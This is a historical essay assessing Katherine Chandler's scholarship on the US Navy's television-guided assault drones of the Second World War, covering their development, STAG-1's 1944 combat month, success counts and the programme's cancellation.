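# Katherine Chandler's history of television-guided assault drones in the Second World War

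## Chandler's study, its sources and the Navy's first drones

An assault drone was a pilotless aircraft carrying a bomb or torpedo, which an operator steered into its target by radio. The United States Navy began work on these weapons in 1940 and fitted them with television cameras. The operator flew the drone from a control plane several miles away, watching the picture from the drone's camera. In September and October 1944, a Navy unit called Special Task Air Group One (STAG-1) launched forty-six drones against Japanese positions in the Solomon Islands. They were TDR-1s, twin-engine plywood aircraft that each carried a 2,000-pound bomb. By then the Navy had decided to cancel the programme.

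Chandler (2014), in *Drone Flight and Failure*, asks what is at stake in calling such an aircraft "unmanned". The word leaves out the people who built and launched it and the person who steered it until it exploded. For the assault drone, she also asks how a live picture from the weapon's nose affected the way its operator saw the enemy, whom he watched close up from a safe distance.

Katherine Chandler took her doctorate in rhetoric at Berkeley, with an emphasis in new media, and is now an associate professor in the Culture and Politics Program at Georgetown, according to Georgetown University's *Kate Chandler*. Her training shows in how she reads code names and photo captions as closely as test results. Beryl Pong, reviewing her later book in Society & Space, recounts that Chandler visited the former nuclear test site in Nevada in 2009 and found out that crews were operating military drones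 from a corner of it. Little about those drones was public at the time, so she turned to older projects.

### One chapter, three versions

Chandler's account of the assault drone exists in three versions, all titled "American Kamikaze". The first is chapter 2 of the thesis, on pages 35 to 57. The second is an essay in the collection *Life in the Age of Drone Warfare* (Parks and Kaplan, 2017), starting on page 89. The third is chapter 2 of Chandler's 2020 book *Unmanning*.

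Ljungbäck (2019), reviewing *Life in the Age of Drone Warfare*, writes that the essay places the weapon within disputes inside the military over its usefulness, and at the centre of debates about humans and nonhumans in war. Both themes already appear throughout the thesis chapter, so the essay looks like a continuation of it.

The book departs further from the thesis. The thesis stops at 1973 and discusses "unmanning" mainly in relation to Cold War reconnaissance aircraft; its chapters on the 1930s and 1940s are grouped under the heading "Targets and Targeting". The book continues to 1992 and applies "unmanning" to every case, and Chandler links the term to her charge that technology serves to disavow politics. Race also seems to matter more in the book. According to Pong's summary, the second chapter focuses on Vladimir Zworykin, the television engineer at the Radio Corporation of America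 (RCA), and Chandler finds American stereotypes of the Japanese suicide bomber in his memoranda. In the thesis she discusses Zworykin's comparison with suicide pilots at length, but applies the word "stereotypes" to a naval officer's letter instead.

The first chapters show the same shift from thesis to book. Both describe how the Navy named its drones and tested them as gunnery targets. In the thesis, Chandler uses the episode to ask how control passed between people and machines. In *Unmanning* (2020), she frames it as a "theater of war", an idea she draws from Joseph Masco's work on how Americans project threats. In her view, the exercises helped create the picture of air combat they were supposed to imitate.

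### What the evidence can show

Most of the thesis's material on the Navy comes from the papers of Delmar Fahrney, the naval officer who ran the drone programme from 1936. Fahrney retired in 1950 and took a contract to write the history of guided missiles. He and his helpers selected 120 volumes of letters and documents, and in 1957 he finished a 1,600-page manuscript, *The History of Pilotless Aircraft and Guided Missiles*, which was never published. The papers and manuscript are now in the US National Archives. Fahrney's progress reports deserve more trust than the manuscript, because he wrote them within weeks of the tests and described crashes in some detail. In the manuscript, where he refers to himself in the third person, he wanted credit for the first guided missile.

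James J. Hall operated television drones for STAG-1 and published a memoir, *American Kamikaze*, in 1984. In its more than three hundred pages, Chandler found only one combat mission that Hall tells in his own voice. For the rest, he reprints the unit's official diary. Kamikaze Images, a website that reviews the memoir, describes these Navy pages as critical to understanding what the squadron did, but almost illegible in many places. The book thus combines Hall's memories from forty years later with a record from the time. The two accounts differ on what a drone struck on 15 October 1944.

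The Navy's film *Service Test of an Assault Drone* records a trial of 30 July 1944 against a beached Japanese freighter at Guadalcanal. It is valuable mainly because it shows what the operator's screen looked like. But STAG-1's commanders wanted the film to win support for the weapon, and the target could not move or return fire. Chandler therefore treats the film as both a test and an idealised performance.

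In Europe, crews steered worn-out B-17 bombers with the Navy's television equipment. Chandler's sources for these flights are Army reports and an operator's recollection, all from the side that flew the drones. The Army judged each flight by whether the aircraft hit its assigned target, and gave reasons when it did not, so its reports are useful on accuracy but contain little about consequences. One summary records a large crater and wrecked barracks on an island off Germany but gives no death toll.

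### A history made of breaks

Earlier historians of pilotless aircraft tended to present their development as a family tree. Newcome includes a diagram of one, with radio-controlled aircraft at the base and branches that lead to target drones, cruise missiles and today's unmanned aircraft. Chandler finds that Armitage, Zaloga, Palmer and Erhard similarly arrange a patchwork of experiments into a progression towards the present.

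Chandler calls her own method "genealogy", a term she takes from the philosopher Michel Foucault, who took it from Nietzsche. In this sense, the word means roughly the opposite of a family tree. A genealogist searches documents for accidents, contradictions and changes of meaning, and distrusts any story in which the subject existed in embryo from the beginning. Chandler therefore treats a crash or a cancelled drone contract as evidence in its own right, whereas a family tree would show it only as a dead end.

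The second half of the method comes from Bruno Latour, a French sociologist of science. Latour describes a technology as a "program of action", a chain of steps towards a result in which people carry out some steps and things carry out others. Chandler therefore studies the drone and its crew together, following a command from the operator's hand through the radio to the rudder. She looks most closely at the moments when the chain breaks, because the people in it become visible then. She also draws on media studies to ask what changes when a radio signal or a picture connects the links.

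The approach suits the assault drone because its classification has kept changing. The wartime services classed it as a guided missile, and Fahrney was still arguing in 1980 that it had been the first guided missile. The Navy now describes it as the first unmanned combat air vehicle. A family tree has to place it on one branch, and the choice depends on when someone draws the tree. The CIA's review of *The Hand Behind Unmanned* (2026) raises a similar concern, faulting that newer history's early chapters for compressing mines, torpedoes and missiles into a single narrative.

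Chandler follows two projects closely and says she sidelines countless others, so her study cannot show how often pilotless aircraft failed in general. Pong values the depth of this narrow focus but thinks it may sometimes give a constricted view of drone history. Chandler also writes with some hindsight when she calls the trials of the 1930s "prescient" and says that early drones "presage" current weapons, since both words treat the early work as an ancestor of today's drones.

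### The target drones

The Navy's first drones were targets for its own gunners. Around the time of the London naval conference that opened in December 1935, Admiral William Standley, the Chief of Naval Operations, watched British crews practise against a radio-controlled aircraft called the Queen Bee. In March 1936 he told the Navy's technical bureaus that the fleet urgently needed something similar. American gunners were training on a fabric sleeve that a piloted aircraft towed along a steady course, and the sleeve could not move like a dive bomber.

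Two of the bureaus had reason for doubt. In September 1924 the Navy had flown a radio-controlled seaplane for about twelve minutes with nobody on board. It landed but then sank because it had a punctured float. Another crashed on take-off that December, and the project lapsed. Standley answered that radios and aircraft had improved, and he put Fahrney in charge of a new attempt.

The name "drone" dates from that November. By Fahrney's account, he and Dr Taylor, the technical director of the Navy Research Laboratory, started from the British "Queen Bee", went through a list of insects, and chose "drone" because it suited a target plane's situation and was "easy to handle". Chamayou writes in *How Drones Turned American Wars Into Manhunts and Humans Into Prey* that the word took on its new meaning only at the outbreak of the Second World War, among artillery trainees. The Navy's papers support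 the earlier date. Fahrney told the naming story two decades later, but his report of December 1936 already calls the laboratory model the "DRONE".

The meaning of the name "drone" is less certain. Chandler interprets it as implying a hierarchy, in which the human controller is the queen and the aircraft is a subservient male whose one task ends in death. Her reading of the aircraft is attractive, but her reading of the controller fits the facts poorly, because the British Queen Bee was the target, not the person controlling it. Fahrney's own explanation doesn't mention a hierarchy.

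Fahrney's team of five engineers had to work out the controls themselves, since the British kept the Queen Bee's apparatus shut in a box. Their transmitter sent eleven tones on a single radio wave. Filters in the aircraft separated the tones, and each could trigger an electrical switch that moved the control surfaces hydraulically. Nine tones were enough to fly the plane, and the other two were spares. Fahrney also planned for a lost signal. If the drone received nothing for two minutes, a timer would put it into a turn. After twenty minutes the controls would go to neutral, set for landing, and the throttle would close.

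In the first flight tests, in 1937, the drone carried a safety pilot who could switch off the radio gear and take over. On the first test, Fahrney sent commands from a control plane while Fred Wallace rode in the drone, which lurched about as if, in Fahrney's words, it had a drunken pilot. Somebody had crossed the wires to the ailerons, the wing flaps that bank an aircraft, so a signal for right produced a left turn. The fault took a while to spot because Wallace kept levelling the plane after each wild manoeuvre. The episode suits Chandler's purposes well because the human backup kept the drone in the air and, by doing so, hid the fault.

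Flying by radio also required its own skills. The engineers first copied a pilot's wheel and column, then found that the drone needed only a brief signal and replaced them with a small stick worked between finger and thumb. Landing was harder because the operator on the ground faced the incoming aircraft, so his left was its right. Fahrney wrote that the operator had to fly as though he were sitting inside it.

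In November 1937 the team left the safety pilot on the ground. They called the flight "Nolo", a pun on "solo" that later came to stand for "no live operator", although Wallace operated the drone by radio for much of the flight. The flight went well until the last seconds. When the ground operator cut the throttle, the nose dropped before he could correct it, and the front wheel broke off.

Gunnery trials began off San Diego on 24 August 1938. The aircraft carrier *Ranger* had a well-trained crew, and its gunners had scored seven hits in earlier sleeve practice, but they scored none against a drone on a simple horizontal run. On the second pass their closest burst was about 300 feet away. The operators then lost control of the drone, and it crashed into the sea. A few weeks later the crew of the *Utah* shot down a diving drone, and their commander dismissed worries about the Navy's defences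 as mistaken. But in March 1939 the same ship's gunners fired some 1,500 rounds at two drones over nine practices, and nobody found a hole in either.

Between 1938 and 1940 the Navy's drone unit logged ninety-nine trials. It lost nineteen drones to mechanical failure, weather or unknown causes, while gunfire hit only seventeen, a poor result for both the drones and the fleet's gunners. In 1940 a Navy board concluded that the fleet's anti-aircraft batteries were ineffective against a determined attack by modern aircraft. Chandler sees the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 as proof, since the Navy's gunners shot down only 29 of 353 Japanese aircraft. That comparison is looser than she allows, because a surprise attack tests gunners' readiness as much as their aim.

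The Army's target drones had a separate origin, which doesn't fit neatly into a family tree of drones. Reginald Denny, a Hollywood actor with a model-aeroplane business, brought a model to a film set, where a studio publicist wanted a story. Denny talked about possibly controlling one by radio, newspapers reported that he was about to do it, and an Army colonel contacted him. Both test flights before Army observers in October 1938 ended in crashes. By 1945 his company had built more than 10,000 target drones.

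The idea of turning the Navy's drone into a weapon arose almost at the start of the project. Chandler writes in *Unmanning* that the project did not purport to be an offensive technology. That is true of the memoranda that launched it, but in his first monthly report, in 1936, the project's commander, Fahrney, recommended that the Navy look into television as a way of guiding an aerial torpedo to its target. The gunnery trials made the Navy more receptive to the suggestion, and in 1939 Admiral Claude Bloch called the step from passive target to offensive weapon "a reasonable development".

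On 22 March 1940 the Navy formally began its assault drone programme by approving the conversion of a TG-2 to radio control. The choice was economical because the TG-2 was an obsolete torpedo plane that Fahrney's team had already been using to control target drones. Fahrney took command and brought key people across from the target-drone work. Robert Jones, who had led the target-drone unit, later commanded STAG-1 in the Pacific.

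An operator still had to see the drone to steer it. In the gunnery trials, this had kept the drone within about a mile of the control plane, even though the radio had worked at twenty-five miles in early tests.

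## How the drone was flown by television, and its results in action

With a television camera in the drone's nose, the operator no longer had to keep the drone in sight, and his control plane could stay well away from the guns around the target.

The Navy developed television control in stages. In February 1940 it ordered a camera, transmitter and receiver that would work in the air, according to its official chronology, the Naval History and Heritage Command's *World War II*. By June 1941 engineers at the Naval Aircraft Factory in Philadelphia could use the picture to tell the pilot of the camera plane when to change course. The next step was to send such corrections to a drone by radio.

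On 7 August 1941 a converted TG-2 made about fifty mock torpedo runs while its operator aimed by television. Walter Webster, who managed the factory, judged all but three satisfactory. For forty minutes the operator could not see the drone while he repeatedly flew it at the target and brought it back to its starting point. The picture stayed clear up to a distance of six miles. These were good results, but a satisfactory run only had to put the drone on a collision course, nobody was shooting at it, and Webster was judging his own factory's work.

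*Interstate BQ-4/TDR* (Parsch, 2005) reports that in April 1942 an operator steered a television drone into a target ship from 30 miles away. STAG-1 later controlled its drones from much closer, with the control planes staying six to eight miles from them in its July 1944 test.

### The TDN and the TDR-1

The TG-2 was only a test aircraft. For production, the Navy wanted a cheap drone that used few scarce materials and would not take factories away from building fighters. The Naval Aircraft Factory designed the TDN, a wooden twin-engine aircraft that first flew in November 1942, but it proved too complicated and expensive for a machine that would fly only one mission. The Navy used its TDNs mostly for tests and training and sent none into combat.

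Interstate's TDR-1 was simpler. The piano maker Wurlitzer made its pressed-wood skin and the bicycle maker Schwinn made its tubular metal frame, according to Air & Space magazine's *The First Drone Strike—in 1944*. Parsch lists a wingspan of 48 feet, two 220-horsepower engines, a range of 425 miles and a speed of 140 miles an hour, which was slow for 1944. Interstate built 189 of them. A pilot could sit in the cockpit for a test or delivery flight, but before an attack the ground crew removed the cockpit and closed the gap with a smooth cover.

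### One attack, step by step

Ships brought the drones to the Russell Islands, and pilots then flew them to airstrips nearer the front. There, ground crews stripped them for pilotless flight and armed them, according to HistoryCentral's *United States Naval Aviation 1910-1995*, a copy of an earlier edition of the Navy's chronology.

The control planes were TBM Avengers, single-engine torpedo bombers that could each control only one drone, according to Pacific Wrecks' *Interstate TDR Assault Drone*. For the July test, they took off forty-five minutes before the first drone was due to leave and waited at their assigned positions. The drones were to follow at three-minute intervals, and a controller on the ground apparently sent the take-off commands. A retaining clip on the nose wheel of drone number 880 failed, the aircraft tipped onto its nose on the runway, and the crew had to send a replacement.

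Once a drone was in the air, the crew of its Avenger took over. One man flew the Avenger while the operator in the rear cockpit flew the drone with a joystick. His commands went by radio to the drone's autopilot, which moved the control surfaces and held the aircraft steady between commands. A radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing radio waves off the surface below, helped keep the drone from flying into the ground or the sea. The radio link was the weak point, because another signal on the same frequency could interfere with the commands. STAG-1 lost two drones on 5 October 1944, apparently for that reason.

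For the final approach, the operator steered by the television picture. A lens in the drone's nose focused the view ahead onto a light-sensitive plate inside the iconoscope, or camera tube. An electron beam scanned the plate line by line and turned the image into an electrical signal, which a transmitter sent to the Avenger. The kinescope, or picture tube, in the Avenger drew the same lines on a small green screen. Chandler swaps the names of the two tubes in one passage of the thesis. Air & Space magazine gives the screen size as five inches; Schechter's *Military Television Equipment Built by RCA* gives seven inches for the receivers in RCA's production sets.

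Chandler's thesis says the picture had 325 lines, which looks like a slip. Schechter gives 350, as does *Airborne Television Demonstrated*, an article in RCA's own magazine, Radio Age, about the system's first public showing in 1946. Schechter's other figures also work out to 350, since the camera scanned 14,000 lines and sent 40 complete pictures each second. Commercial television in 1946 used 525 lines. Chandler also connects the drones with the image orthicon, a later and more sensitive camera tube. Schechter dates the first contract for image orthicon cameras of this type to 1944, and earlier production cameras used iconoscopes, so STAG-1's drones probably did too.

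The Navy's code name for this television system was "Block", so STAG-1's War Diary lists "block failure" as the cause of some crashes. If the picture failed, the drone might still respond to its controls, but the operator could not see where to steer it. Hall recalled in his memoir that the tropical climate wrecked electronic equipment.

If the television picture did not fail, the operator kept the target in the crosshairs as it grew on the screen, until the drone struck and the screen went black. The bomb was supposed to explode on impact, but at least three bombs failed to do so during the month of combat.

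### The test of 30 July 1944

Four drones reached the beached freighter, the *Yamazuki Maru*, between 13:59 and 14:15. Chandler counts two hits in the thesis, but Air & Space magazine reports that three drones struck the ship and two of them exploded.

The War Diary, which Pacific Wrecks' *Special Task Air Group One (STAG-1)* quotes at length, matches the magazine's account. It records hits by the first, third and fourth drones, though the third drone's bomb did not explode. The second drone overshot by about ten feet. But in Pacific Wrecks' own description of the test, the third drone landed in the water off the port bow, then skipped and spun across the surface. The accounts therefore differ only on the third drone, whose bomb was a dud, and all are compatible with two effective strikes from four drones, or 50 per cent.

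### A month in combat

STAG-1 attacked on eleven days between 27 September and 26 October, first from Stirling Island and later from Green Island as well. The first target was a 460-foot merchant ship, stranded off the south coast of Bougainville, on which the Japanese had mounted anti-aircraft guns. One of the four drones disappeared on the way, and another came down 30 yards beyond the ship and did not explode. A third probably hit the port side towards the stern, and the fourth flew through anti-aircraft fire and exploded amidships.

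The bridge to Matupi Island at Rabaul, the main Japanese base in the region, was much harder to hit, and none of the eight drones sent there succeeded. On 9 October Japanese gunners shot down two of the first four drones and perhaps a third, and the last crashed into the sea with a mechanical fault. Four more drones tried on 15 October. According to the diary, one had a mechanical failure and the other three lost their television picture. Hall, who was operating one of those three, blamed its controls instead.

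On 19 and 20 October the unit tried using the drones as bombers. The operator released bombs by radio over gun positions on Ballale Island, and on the second day he was then supposed to crash the drone into the stranded ship off Bougainville. Only one of the three drones sent that day did both. Its bombs fell on either side of the guns, and it then hit the ship amidships.

The best results came at the end. On 23 October six drones scored three hits on stranded ships. Three days later a drone demolished the lighthouse at Cape St George, which had survived an attack on 18 October, and two others hit their target area in the town of Rabaul. STAG-1 used its last two drones on 28 October as targets for American anti-aircraft gunners, who shot down one on its fifth pass and the other on its third.

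STAG-1 lost more drones to equipment failures than to Japanese gunfire. According to the diary, six were lost to "material failure", four to trouble with the television and two to radio interference. Gunfire brought down two drones and may have brought down two more. A few others crashed or vanished without a stated cause.

### Counting the hits

The diary's entries add up to 46 drones, the same total that Chandler and HistoryCentral give. The number of successes is harder to determine because the accounts count different things.

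| What is counted | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Drones that "were detonated" (Chandler's thesis) | 29 of 46 | 63% |
| Drones that reached the target area (HistoryCentral) | 29 of 46 | 63% |
| Hits, out of all drones launched (HistoryCentral) | 18 of 46 | 39% |
| Hits, out of drones that reached the target area (HistoryCentral) | 18 of 29 | 62% |
| Drones that struck their targets (Newcome) | 31 of 50 | 62% |

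Chandler's figure of 29 is very probably the official figure of 29, mislabelled. The diary records cases of drones reaching the target area without exploding, and of drones exploding without reaching it. The drone that hit between the lighthouse tower and the radar on 18 October did not explode. On 9 October, a drone that Japanese gunners had shot down exploded on the side of a volcano.

The official 18 hits consist of six on ships, one on the lighthouse and eleven on other targets, which were mostly guns, caves and town districts. The six on ships match the diary if the "probable" hit of 27 September counts. The diary records only six drones hitting the other targets they were sent to attack, so the remaining five hits must be drones that exploded nearby, such as the two on Poporang Island that came down "in the general area" of the gun positions. A strict count would be 13 hits from 46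 launches, or 28 per cent.

Newcome's figures are the hardest to explain. Adding the four drones from the July test to the 46 would give Newcome's 50. Air & Space magazine reports that 15 of the 46 drones were lost before they reached their objective, which leaves 31. If Newcome's 31 has the same origin, it counts drones that reached the objective, not drones that hit it. The magazine estimates that perhaps half of those 31 hit the target or came close enough to damage it.

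The lighthouse is the only target the diary describes as demolished, although a drone that hit a road junction in Rabaul on 17 October set off a large second explosion. Five of the six hits on ships struck the same stranded wreck, which could not be sunk. Often nobody could tell what a drone had done. According to a report Chandler quotes, most of the other targets were "either barely distinguishable or could not be seen at all" on the television screen. The Navy concluded in its own review that the drone could make precise attacks if the target was large and distinct enough to show up on the screen.

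That is a serious restriction for a weapon meant to sink warships. Every ship STAG-1 attacked was aground, so the month's results cannot show how an operator would have done against a moving ship.

IEEE-USA InSight notes that the drones became more effective as operators gained experience, though it considers the military effect of television-guided weapons insignificant. By the strict count, STAG-1 scored four hits with its first 24 drones and nine with its last 22. But the first group includes all eight drones sent to the Matupi bridge, and the second had more ships to aim at. With numbers this small, the choice of targets could account for much of the difference.

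### The flying bombers in Europe

In Europe, the Army and Navy tried television guidance on a far heavier weapon, an old bomber packed with several tons of explosives. It was too heavy to take off by remote control, so a crew of two took it up, waited until a control plane had command of it, and parachuted out over England. The operator then flew it towards a German target.

On 12 August 1944 the Navy lieutenants Joseph Kennedy, elder brother of the future president, and Wilford Willy took off with 21,170 pounds of explosives. Their bomber blew up over the English coast before they could jump, killing both men. Webb, writing for the Warfare History Network, reports that about fifty people on the ground were injured. He identifies the target as a site for long-range guns in northern France, which British bombers had already put out of action in July. The Navy's chronology, however, lists it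 as a launching site for V-1 flying bombs.

Investigators never established the cause. According to Webb, the suspected cause was the television camera, which Willy had just switched on. The camera lacked electrical shielding, and its emissions may have tripped a relay that set off the detonator.

Chandler describes the aircraft in these missions as B-17s. The Army's bombers were B-17s, but Kennedy's was a PB4Y-1, the Navy's version of the B-24 Liberator. In July 1944 the Navy had formed a special unit to fly converted Liberators against German launching sites. The bomber sent to Helgoland on 3 September was probably another of them, though Webb also calls it a B-17. Webb says a Navy man was controlling it, and the Army summary Chandler quotes mentions PV-1 control planes. PV-1 was the Navy's designation for the Lockheed Ventura. The serial number Webb gives for the bomber, 63945, also has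 five digits, like the Navy number of Kennedy's aircraft, 32271.

The results were worse than in the Pacific. In the thesis, Chandler counts twelve bombers flown under television control in 1944. Only one (about 8 per cent) hit its assigned target, a German oil refinery. The Army blamed most of the failures on the weather and some on its own personnel, and said the equipment may have caused two. It conceded that the damage to the enemy had been unsatisfactory but concluded that the flights had proved the weapon's value.

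## Why the Navy ended the programme

Admiral Ernest King cancelled the assault drone on 8 September 1944, nineteen days before STAG-1 launched the first attack of its month in combat. The reasons for his decision must therefore lie in the preceding years, when the Navy's plans grew much faster than its supply of drones.

### From one converted aircraft to an order for 2,000

Engineers at RCA first discussed television-guided weapons with the Navy in 1935. Two years later a Navy board heard Zworykin present his ideas and thanked him for a thorough study, but declined to fund them. In March 1940 the Bureau of Aeronautics, which paid for the Navy's aircraft, approved the conversion of the first TG-2.

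Chandler writes in the thesis that King gave this approval as chief of the bureau. She also attributes a January 1941 letter to him, urging the Naval Aircraft Factory to push the work "to a conclusion". But King had left the post in June 1936, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's list of bureau chiefs. John Towers, whom Chandler presents as the programme's leading opponent, was chief from June 1939 to October 1942. If both documents came from the chief of the bureau, they came from Towers.

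In a passage that Chandler quotes, Fahrney wrote that Towers gave the idea "his strong support during the development phase". Werrell (1985) reports in *The Evolution of the Cruise Missile* that in November 1941 the bureau's chief ordered 200 assault drones, half of them converted torpedo bombers and half new aircraft. Towers was still chief then, so he had funded the experiment as chief, and his later quarrel with the programme's supporters was about its size and timing.

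After Pearl Harbor the Navy took the torpedo bombers back for training, and in early April 1942 the bureau ordered 100 TDNs and 100 TDR-1s instead. On 9 April an operator 20 miles from his drone steered it towards a destroyer and released a torpedo 300 yards from the ship. The torpedo passed underneath as planned. Ten days later an operator in a control plane 30 miles away flew a drone into a raft being towed at eight knots. The raft is probably the "target ship" in Parsch's account. These tests are better evidence than anything from the Solomons that the drone could hit a moving target, though neither target was firing at it.

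By then Captain Oscar Smith of the Bureau of Ordnance was a determined advocate of the programme. Eight days after Pearl Harbor, without knowing about Fahrney's work, Smith had proposed a radio-controlled aircraft to do the work of a suicide pilot. He visited the project in February 1942 and pressed the Navy to speed it up. In May the Navy approved mass production, and King, by now chief of naval operations, wanted the drone ready for combat as soon as possible. The proposal called for 1,000 to 5,000 drones. Its supporters argued that a small first batch would waste the advantage of surprise, as they thought the British had with tanks and the Germans with poison gas in the First World War.

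Towers asked for 500 drones and suggested the name "Option" for the project. In a letter of 29 June he objected to "premature commitments of funds, materials and personnel" that the Navy needed elsewhere. Werrell puts these commitments at $235 million and 10,000 men, including 1,300 aviators. He calls the situation a "Catch 22" because King did not want to use the drone in small numbers, while Towers did not want to produce it until it had proved better than conventional weapons. King accepted the lower figure in August, but the figure later changed.

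| Date | Decision | Drones planned |
|---|---|---|
| November 1941 | First order | 200 |
| April 1942 | Replacement order after Pearl Harbor | 200 |
| May 1942 | Expansion | 1,000 |
| August 1942 | Reduction at Towers's request | 500 |
| March 1943 | Second expansion | 2,000 |
| March 1944 | Reduction | 388 |
| September 1944 | Cancellation | none |

The figures in the table are Werrell's. Chandler describes a separate plan for three Special Task Air Groups to fly the drones, with more than 3,000 people, 99 control planes and 891 drones, or nine for each control plane. Smith, now a commodore, ran the programme, and training began at Clinton, Oklahoma, in 1942. Yet in early 1943 the Navy had only twelve finished TDNs.

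In October 1942 the Navy promoted Towers and sent him to command its flyers in the Pacific, so he had no control over the bureau's orders when the total rose to 2,000. Time magazine considered the move a demotion for naval aviation, because his job in Washington went to a "battleship admiral".

### The cuts and the cancellation

Chandler writes that Towers went on to resist the drone as "Commander of the Pacific Fleet". Admiral Chester Nimitz held that post, and in Werrell's account Nimitz did not want the weapon. He saw no reason to deploy an untried drone when carrier aircraft seemed to do everything better. Chandler may therefore have attributed Nimitz's objection to Towers, who served under him. She also writes that in 1943 Towers ordered Fahrney to stop contacting the chief of naval operations about the drones. The bureau had a different chief by then, so the date or the name may be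 wrong.

In February 1944 Captain H. B. Temple, an ally of Towers, took charge of the Navy's guided missiles. The reduction to 388 drones followed in March, and many of the people trained for the programme went to other work. Fahrney spent 1944 and 1945 in a logistics job, his only post between 1936 and 1950 unrelated to drones or missiles.

The drones also missed the invasion of Eniwetok, in the Marshall Islands. It was planned for May 1944, and STAG-1 had been preparing to support it, but the campaign went so well that American forces took the island in February, before the unit could get there. Smith then persuaded King to allow a combat test elsewhere, and the one remaining group went to the Russell Islands in June. Robert Jones, its commander, still had to find somebody willing to use it. He showed the film of the July test to Brigadier General Larkin on Bougainville, who agreed that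 there were suitable targets, and Jones got a thirty-day trial.

King cancelled the programme to save money and to concentrate on newer work in propulsion, aerodynamics and electronics. The Navy offered the whole programme, including the drones, control sets and staff, to the Army Air Forces. Their commander, General Henry Arnold, declined on 25 October, the day before STAG-1's last attack. The Navy then reassigned the men, loaded the unit's thirty Avengers onto a barge and dumped them in a lagoon. In a letter to Jones that November, Smith described the programme as "dead, buried, and dismembered", and predicted that engineers would make accurate robot planes 10 or 15 years after the war.

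### A poor weapon or poor support?

The Navy had good technical reasons to doubt the programme. The TDR-1 was slow and could make only simple manoeuvres, its operators often could not make out a target on the screen, and the programme had run over budget. According to Werrell, Interstate could not deliver drones at the rate its contract required, crews found them hard to maintain in the field, and investigators of one crash found a structural defect. In combat, STAG-1 lost more drones to equipment failures than to Japanese gunfire.

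But some of these weaknesses came from the Navy's own choices. Werrell thinks the decision to avoid the established aircraft makers held the drone back. Parsch records four prototypes of a faster version, the TD3R, with engines about twice as powerful as the TDR-1's, and an order for forty more that the Navy cancelled. The method could therefore have achieved better results than the TDR-1 did in 1944.

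The progress of the war is a stronger explanation. In 1942 the Navy was short of carriers and might have welcomed the drone, but no drones were ready. By 1944 it had drones, but its carriers were already defeating the Japanese fleet. An officer could have thought the drone worked fairly well and still seen no reason to keep paying for it.

Fahrney blamed Towers. He wrote in his manuscript that Towers had been one of the first naval pilots and was "reluctant to concede that an aviator would be displaced by a robot". Werrell confirms that naval aviators opposed the programme, so Fahrney had some grounds for the charge. But Fahrney also mentioned that Towers had seen earlier aerial torpedoes fail, which is a more ordinary reason for caution. Chandler quotes Towers on the drone at length only from the letter of June 1942, in which he worried about resources and did not mention displaced pilots.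 Not all aviators opposed the programme, either. King, who was an aviator himself, as the Naval History and Heritage Command notes, had supported the drone for more than two years before he cancelled it.

The Army also rejected the drone, and its officers had no stake in the quarrel between Smith and Towers. The Army borrowed a TDR-1 in April 1943, tested it until December and ordered none. Even Arnold, a firm supporter of flying bombs, turned the programme down. The Army had competing projects of its own, but its refusal makes it hard to blame the drone's fate on one hostile admiral.

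Vannevar Bush, who had directed the government's Office of Scientific Research and Development during the war, was harsher. In a 1947 letter he called the project a "fiasco" and blamed "enthusiasts of little grasp" for writing the military requirements. Chandler gives no reference for the letter, and the lines she quotes contain no evidence for his view. His criticism fits the decision to plan for 2,000 drones when the Navy had about a dozen, but it seems unfair to the early experiments, in which Fahrney's team got television guidance working with a few converted aircraft.

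### Chandler's open question

Chandler explains the dispute using the work of Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist who studied the guidance of nuclear missiles in *Inventing Accuracy*. MacKenzie argued that missiles became more accurate because institutions wanted accuracy and paid for it, not as a natural result of technical progress. He also found that different groups treated missile guidance as a solution to different problems, which scholars call "interpretative flexibility". Chandler applies this idea to the drone, which Smith saw as a pilot who would not falter and Towers saw as a replacement for his aviators.

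Many scholars who use this approach expect such disputes to end in "closure", when one version of a technology wins and the argument stops. Chandler doubts that the cancellation settled the dispute, since the armed forces later adopted armed drones. She leaves open whether television guidance was not yet good enough for war or the Navy was not yet ready to accept it. Her wording is sometimes less neutral, as when she writes that the systems "were failed, even before they had been used in war", which implies that the Navy let them down.

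MacKenzie's idea fits the 1942 argument well, though the two problems were probably not quite the ones Chandler names. King's side wanted a surprise weapon, which made sense only in large numbers. Towers had to supply the rest of naval aviation and wanted proof before he committed people and money. This reading relies on what the two sides wrote at the time, whereas Chandler bases her view of Towers on Fahrney's later opinion of him.

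The idea cannot settle who was right, but the evidence supports a fuller answer than Chandler gives. Under any commander, the TDR-1 would have been slow and its picture poor, and the carriers would still have been winning. Towers's limit of 500 did not hold production back, since the Navy had replaced it with 2,000 by March 1943 and fewer than 300 TDNs and TDR-1s were built in total. The dispute and the later cuts had more effect on how many trained crews remained in 1944, how long that year's trial lasted and whether the TD3R reached a combat unit. With more support, the drone might have had a longer trial against better targets, but it is hard to see how that would have made Nimitz need it.

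### Fahrney as a witness

The dated letters from Towers and King in Fahrney's papers are good evidence of what each man wanted. Fahrney's explanation of Towers's motives deserves more caution, because he was describing the man he blamed for the loss of his programme. Werrell's book is the best check on Fahrney, but it is not fully independent because Werrell also cites the manuscript, alongside a 1981 dissertation by Berend Bruins and a 1963 history of naval electronics by L. S. Howeth.

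Lee Pearson, the Navy's technical historian, reported in 1960 that Fahrney believed the manuscript needed only a "cleaning up", but Pearson wanted much more research and a complete rewrite. That November, Fahrney appealed to Rear Admiral Paul Stroop, chief of the Bureau of Naval Weapons, and wrote that he cared more about the Navy's place in history than his own. Stroop replied that the Naval Institute, which had considered the manuscript, could not rewrite it.

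Pearson also noted that he and his colleagues were trying to restrict the text to "Official Use Only" because of its poor quality, although it was probably in the public domain. Chandler finds this suspicious, since Fahrney had argued that the Navy abandoned a workable weapon. She asks whether the manuscript was inadequate or had no audience yet. Her own description largely supports Pearson, because she found the manuscript disorganised and hard to read, with claims that went beyond the evidence. She cites no document showing that anyone restricted it because of its argument. Fahrney often copied reports word for word, which made for a bad history but lets later historians read the reports and draw their own conclusions.

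### Missile, cruise missile, drone

When Fahrney finished the manuscript in 1957, ballistic missiles were the most important new weapons, and a slow, radio-controlled aircraft seemed a mistaken line of development. He tried again in the early 1980s, as interest in cruise missiles grew. In March 1981 he wrote to John Newbauer, the editor of *Astronautics and Aeronautics*, that the Navy had built the first successful guided missiles because Germany's V-1 and V-2 "had no guidance systems". This was wrong, because the V-1 had an autopilot with gyroscopes, a compass and an altitude control, as Werrell describes, although nobody steered it by radio. Newbauer replied that some of Fahrney's claims were "off the mark". In January 1982 the magazine published a more modest article by Fahrney that presented the Navy's pilotless aircraft as the origin of the cruise missile.

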